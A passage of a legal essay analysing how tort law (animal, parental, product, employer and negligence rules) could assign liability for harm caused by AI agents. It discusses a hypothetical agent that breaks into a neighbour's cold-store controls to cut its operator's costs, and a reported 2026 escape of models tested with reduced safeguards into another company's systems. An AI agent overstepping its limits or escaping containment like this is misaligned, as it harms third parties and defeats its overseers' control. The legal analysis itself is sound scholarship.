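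Neither side's description fits a current language model very well. The model's behavior depends largely on billions of numbers that training produces and nobody writes, so Johnson and Verdicchio's picture of a team coding the robot's instructions is out of date in this respect. Danaher's point about breeding comes closer, since a breeder also selects for results without designing the brain that produces them. But a breeder works over generations and cannot revise an animal once it is born, whereas a developer can retrain a model, go back to an earlier version and put filters around it. Hardly anyone would think it cruel to leave such filters on, including the safety classifiers that the operators in Hilbert's case switched off.

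Danaher is therefore more convincing about knowledge, and Johnson and Verdicchio about control. Control probably matters more for choosing between the two sets of rules, because someone who can change the design can prevent harm in a way that a dog owner cannot. That favours product rules, at least for claims against developers. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) disagrees, arguing that neither product liability nor negligence works for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, attributes such views to "technological exceptionalism" and points out that human decisions are imperfect too.

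### Lion tamers

Those who think the ordinary rules fail often propose treating AI like a wild animal. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would apply the strict liability that covers abnormally dangerous activities, because AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, a court applying negligence law would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a poorly understood system at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not that decision was reasonable.

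Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against applying strict liability, the standard for lion tamers and dynamite users, to all AI, and calls the idea a "siren song". Henderson's reason is that AI activities differ too much for a single rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the risks of an AI demolition robot. Henderson also expects negligence and product liability to work better than their critics think, because courts have long adapted them to new technologies. Legislation for particular fields could address potential catastrophes, and insurance could cover most harm that is not a tort. Henderson argues that no current theory of tort law could justify a separate system for AI alone.

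The treadmill example is a good argument against a blanket rule, but not against the animal analogy. Common-law judges already treat wolves and dogs differently because wolves are more dangerous. A legislature could draw the same distinction for AI, and a rule based on danger would not need a special theory for AI. Such a rule would be harder to apply, however, if the treadmill and the demolition robot ran on the same model. Henderson's confidence in negligence also does not answer Noema's objection, unless regulators decide which systems companies may train and release.

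### What the neighbour recovers

The table applies the rules to the $60,000 of vaccines. It assumes that the court has identified either the developer or the wholesaler as the keeper or parent, and that a careful defendant can prove that it took care.

| The model counts as | Careful defendant, no warning | Defendant knew of an earlier break-in and took all reasonable care | Defendant knew and did nothing |
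|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal (US) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Domestic animal (US) | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Child (US, § 316) | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Pet (Germany) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Working animal or child (Germany) | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |

In Germany, treating the agent as an animal rather than a child helps the neighbour only if the agent counts as a pet, and an agent that manages a company's electricity is clearly a working animal. Even for pets, according to Mayrhofer, the Federal Court of Justice denies strict liability when the animal merely follows a person's will, as when a horse obeys its rider completely. A keeper might argue that an agent told to cut the electricity bill was also merely following a person's will. Mayrhofer thinks the court's view is too narrow, because strict liability should spare victims from having to find out who was in control.

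In the United States, the domestic animal and the child differ only in the middle column, where the neighbour's case depends on what the defendant knew. Copies of a model are identical, so a break-in by one copy puts the developer on notice about all of them, whereas one dog's bite is no evidence about the dog next door. After retraining the model, the developer could argue that it now keeps a different animal. Mayrhofer adds that under the newer American Restatement the tendency must be abnormal for the animal's kind, and the keeper must have known or had to know of it. If all current models sometimes broke through locks to reach a goal, the tendency would not be abnormal, and the neighbour would have to argue that the whole kind should be classed with wild animals such as wolves.

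The domestic-animal rule could also discourage testing. A developer that looks hard for dangerous tendencies will find more of them, and will then be strictly liable for harm it would otherwise have to pay for only if it was careless. Extending the rule to keepers who should have known about a dangerous tendency reduces this problem but does not remove it, since some tendencies show up only in expensive tests. Ramakrishnan stresses how heavily society relies on developers to discover such risks, and calls liability after the event, on its own, "in certain respects perverse". Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate.

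## Whether developers can control and foresee what their systems do

Under section 316, the usual American rule for parents, a victim must show that the parent was able to control the child and should have known of the need to do so. Developers can respond that they no longer controlled the system once other people were using it, and that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Neither argument would help them under the strict French rule, so both matter mainly if a court borrows a rule based on fault.

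### Who is in control after release

Before release, a developer has much more control than any parent. After release, its control depends mostly on where the model runs.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still watch it, correct it and switch it off. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was meant to learn conversation from Twitter users, and in March 2016 it began posting racist messages. *Servers and Waiters* (Cofone, 2018) uses Tay as an example of behaviour that a system's makers could hardly anticipate. Microsoft could stop Tay, however, and did so after sixteen hours.

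A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives up control of the model. Anyone can download a copy, retrain it and run it without the developer's knowledge. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a non-profit organisation that gives job training to a wayward youth. If the youth later commits a tort while working for somebody else, he is not acting as the organisation's agent. Ramakrishnan uses the comparison to argue against vicarious liability, but it applies equally well to liability for negligent supervision, because a developer cannot supervise copies it has no access to.

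The developer could still be liable for ordinary negligence, since a company can be careless in publishing the weights, as a parent can be in lending a child the car. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uploads a model without training it to avoid harmful output, and a downloaded copy falsely calls someone a convicted arsonist. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that this person should have a claim against the developer. Whether there should be a claim is much less clear if the developer installed safeguards and somebody else removed them, because such claims could make open publication too expensive. In that case, Hilbert would reduce the developer's share of the liability and increase the share of those who deployed or used the altered model.

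The flower wholesaler's agent falls between these cases. The model runs on the developer's computers, but the wholesaler gave the agent its task and its access to the building's controls. The developer can retrain the model and look for problems across all its customers, while the wholesaler can restrict or turn off this one agent. If control makes someone a parent, both qualify, each for a different part of the agent's conduct.

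In *Whodunit?*, a law journal comment from May 2026, Pearson proposes that most end users should be liable for what an AI system did only if the victim proves they were reckless, not merely careless. Pearson defines recklessness as thinking of the possible harm and ignoring it. Users would lose this protection if they had expertise in AI, had already seen the same model do something similar, or had deliberately chosen a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous. In other cases the victim would claim against the developer or, if a different company had brought the model to market, against that company.

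Pearson's main example is an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a slander that an AI system made up. The protection makes sense in that case, but it is harder to justify for a business that connects an agent to its control systems. The wholesaler would also escape liability for a first careless accident if it knew little about AI. Pearson suggests that companies could remove the protection by making new users take a tutorial, since users would then know the risks. But if a short tutorial were enough, every company would add one, and users would be liable again.

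Pearson rejects the child analogy for developers as well as users. One reason is that a mother with a difficult child can ask her own parents for advice, while OpenAI has no earlier generation to consult about ChatGPT. This argument gets weaker every year because developers have a growing record of tests, accidents and lawsuits to learn from. How much they should have learned from it is a question of foreseeability.

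### Unpredictable behaviour and foreseeable harm

If designers could predict every choice a system would have to make, they could write instructions for each one, and the system would not need to learn. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* concludes from this that AI systems are largely unforeseeable by design.

A developer might argue in court that an AI system's unpredictable behaviour was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so unexpected that it frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability. In *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, Kowert (2017) compares new AI software to a child's brain, and accepts that experiences after the sale shape it and that the developer cannot predict how it will solve the problems it meets. But Kowert expects the defence to fail in most cases, because American courts have become much less willing to excuse defendants on this ground.

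In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway carelessly spilled petrol in a street. The court held that the railway could be liable if a man had carelessly ignited the petrol by lighting a cigar, but not if he had set fire to it on purpose. Most courts now ask only whether the later event was foreseeable, even if it was a crime. In *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a New York construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The contractor had allegedly failed to secure the site. The court let a jury decide whether the accident was foreseeable, because the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated". Kowert also quotes Judge Posner's remark that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger.

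*Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* concedes that foreseeing the type of harm is usually enough, but argues that advanced systems may eventually cause almost any type of harm, including types nobody had thought of. If courts then called every harm foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit anyone's liability.

Hilbert defends the usual rule by extending the comparison with a die. Suppose a die does damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. Its maker can calculate how often this will happen. Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01 per cent, which is about right for five sixes (1 in 7,776), but the chance of five of any number is about 0.08 per cent (1 in 1,296). In a million sets of five rolls, the maker should expect about 772 such runs. The same die is therefore six times as likely to do damage if the harm is defined as "five of a kind" rather than "five sixes".

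The example works less well for a language model, because its developer has to estimate the odds from tests that may miss rare behaviour. Hilbert adds that a clear warning might shift responsibility from the die's maker to its user. That seems fair to someone who chose to roll the die, but a warning doesn't protect a stranger like the neighbour, who never agreed to the risk.

How broadly a court describes the harm would probably decide the neighbour's case too.

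| Description of the neighbour's loss | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| An agent switches off a cold store's refrigeration to cut a flower wholesaler's electricity bill | Almost certainly not |
| An agent breaks into a stranger's system to reach its goal | Yes, at least since the incidents of summer 2026 |
| An AI system damages somebody's property | Yes, always |

The narrowest description would excuse nearly every developer, and the broadest would excuse none. Kowert describes how more and more courts choose between them, by asking whether the harm was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If the developer was careless because it released an agent it knew tended to get around locks, the middle description applies and the neighbour's loss was foreseeable. If its only mistake was to leave the agent bad at arithmetic, a break-in is not one of the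 risks that made this careless. The worry about limitless liability is therefore overstated, at least while victims must prove a particular failure.

Foreseeable harm is also not enough to prove negligence. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that one agent in a thousand causes a $60,000 loss each year, an expected loss of $60 per agent. A developer that left out a $20 filter was careless, but one that left out a $200 filter was not, and the neighbour would bear her own loss. Under strict liability she would recover in both cases.

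Kowert doubts that developers will often win on this point. After an accident, the victim's expert can nearly always describe a safer design, and a jury may think the fix would have taken only a few more lines of code. It may not be possible to fix a trained model that way. If hindsight affects juries as strongly as Kowert fears, negligence could become almost as demanding as strict liability for developers whose cases reach a jury.

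### Cofone's choice of analogy

Cofone argues that foreseeability also helps determine which analogy a court should use. He rates adults, children, animals, companies and tools by how unpredictable they are and how much agency they have, including their ability to respond to legal incentives. By these measures, a self-driving car of 2018 comes closest to a domesticated animal. The manufacturer would be strictly liable for failures of the driving software, because the manufacturer is best placed to predict and prevent them. Treating the car as a child would instead lead to liability for negligent supervision. Cofone thinks this would encourage the wrong kind of care, since the car needs careful design beforehand rather than active supervision afterwards.

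This argument relies on a stricter rule for dog owners than the traditional common law. Cofone treats the owner as liable even if the dog has never bitten anyone before, which is the rule under many state statutes.

The scheme also gives an odd result for today's AI agents, which are less predictable than a car that follows traffic rules. Cofone's table compares something with high unpredictability and high agency to a child, which leads to negligence liability, and something with very high unpredictability and low agency to a wild animal, which leads to strict liability. The developer's liability would become lighter as its agent became more like a person. Cofone expects control to matter most once AI systems have real agency, but this would help only where the developer still had some control.

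### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being evaluated with reduced safeguards entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hilbert appears to describe this escape without naming Hugging Face. Two months before the incident, Pearson had argued against the wild-animal analogy, partly by saying that an AI model would not "break out of your computer", or at least not yet.

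OpenAI could hardly argue that it had lost control to a customer, because it had trained the models and was testing them itself. The four and a half days that Hilbert reports also left time for someone to step in.

Whether the harm was foreseeable again depends on how it is described. Nobody may have expected the models to pick this particular company, but the test was meant to measure how well they could hack, so unauthorised access was the obvious danger. OpenAI's best defence would be that it reasonably expected the test environment to contain them. A court applying negligent supervision would need evidence about the environment, the monitoring and any earlier escapes. Judges as demanding as those in *Lott*, the Illinois case about the teenage driver, might require an earlier escape of much the same kind. Ordinary negligence looks easier to prove, because disabling safeguards creates a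 need for stronger containment. Hugging Face would still lose if the containment had been reasonable.

Under a strict liability rule, none of this evidence would matter, because Hugging Face would have to prove only that the models caused its loss. In a negligence claim, an American court might still refuse compensation if that loss consisted of staff time and investigation costs, because the harm would be purely financial.

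The case also shows a gap in the product rules that Johnson and Verdicchio prefer to animal rules. Ramakrishnan explains that American product liability covers products a company has sold or distributed, so it may not cover a model that does damage while its developer is still using it internally. The parental analogy fits this situation well, since parents are responsible for children who still live at home.

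### Reaching the same results without parents

Under Lior's alternative, the employer analogy, victims would not have to prove that the developer or user was careless. But employers are liable only for what employees do as part of their work. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that a user sends to buy party supplies and that defrauds a stranger in an unrelated dealing along the way. The fraud is probably outside the job, so the victim would have no claim against the "employer". The neighbour has a stronger claim, because the agent broke into her system to do what the wholesaler had asked.

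The employer analogy also requires a wrong by the employee, so a court would have to decide whether the software itself had behaved carelessly. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible, repeating an error in a database its developer supplied. If it was reasonable for the chatbot to rely on the database, the "employee" did nothing wrong, and the developer escapes vicarious liability even if it chose the database carelessly. Under ordinary negligence, a court would instead look at the developer's own conduct.

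Ramakrishnan would therefore keep negligence but make it easier to prove. Under the proposed malfunction doctrine, a victim could get the case to a jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something closely analogous to a crime, without having to show what the developer did wrong. The neighbour could use this rule, since a person who broke into a cold store's controls would be committing a crime. A stronger version would presume fault, so the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. An American court could then reach much the same result as the German rule for parents without comparing the developer to a parent.

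*Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* also proposes presumed negligence, but sets out in advance how companies could avoid the presumption. They would have to monitor their systems, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching them. A company that failed to do this would be liable; otherwise, the victim would have to prove negligence in the usual way. This list is more useful to a developer than an instruction to behave like a good parent, although an emergency brake is little use for a copy that somebody else has downloaded and altered.

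### What legislators have chosen

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules for keeping AI companies careful, so gaps in liability law matter. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that current law is sufficient. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

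Two proposals in Congress, as Stanciuc described them in October 2026, would fill the gap differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This is close to negligent supervision, and the dispute in the Hugging Face case would be whether the limits during the test were reasonable. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as French law does with parents, so OpenAI's precautions would be no defence.

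California has already enacted a narrower rule, Assembly Bill 316. According to Ramakrishnan, it prohibits defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. But the neighbour would still need a valid claim, such as negligence, and the developer could presumably still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm.

The European Union relies on product liability. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale, so a manufacturer cannot simply deny responsibility for what it learns later. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It would not help the neighbour, because it does not cover damage to property used only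 for professional purposes, and her vaccines were business stock.
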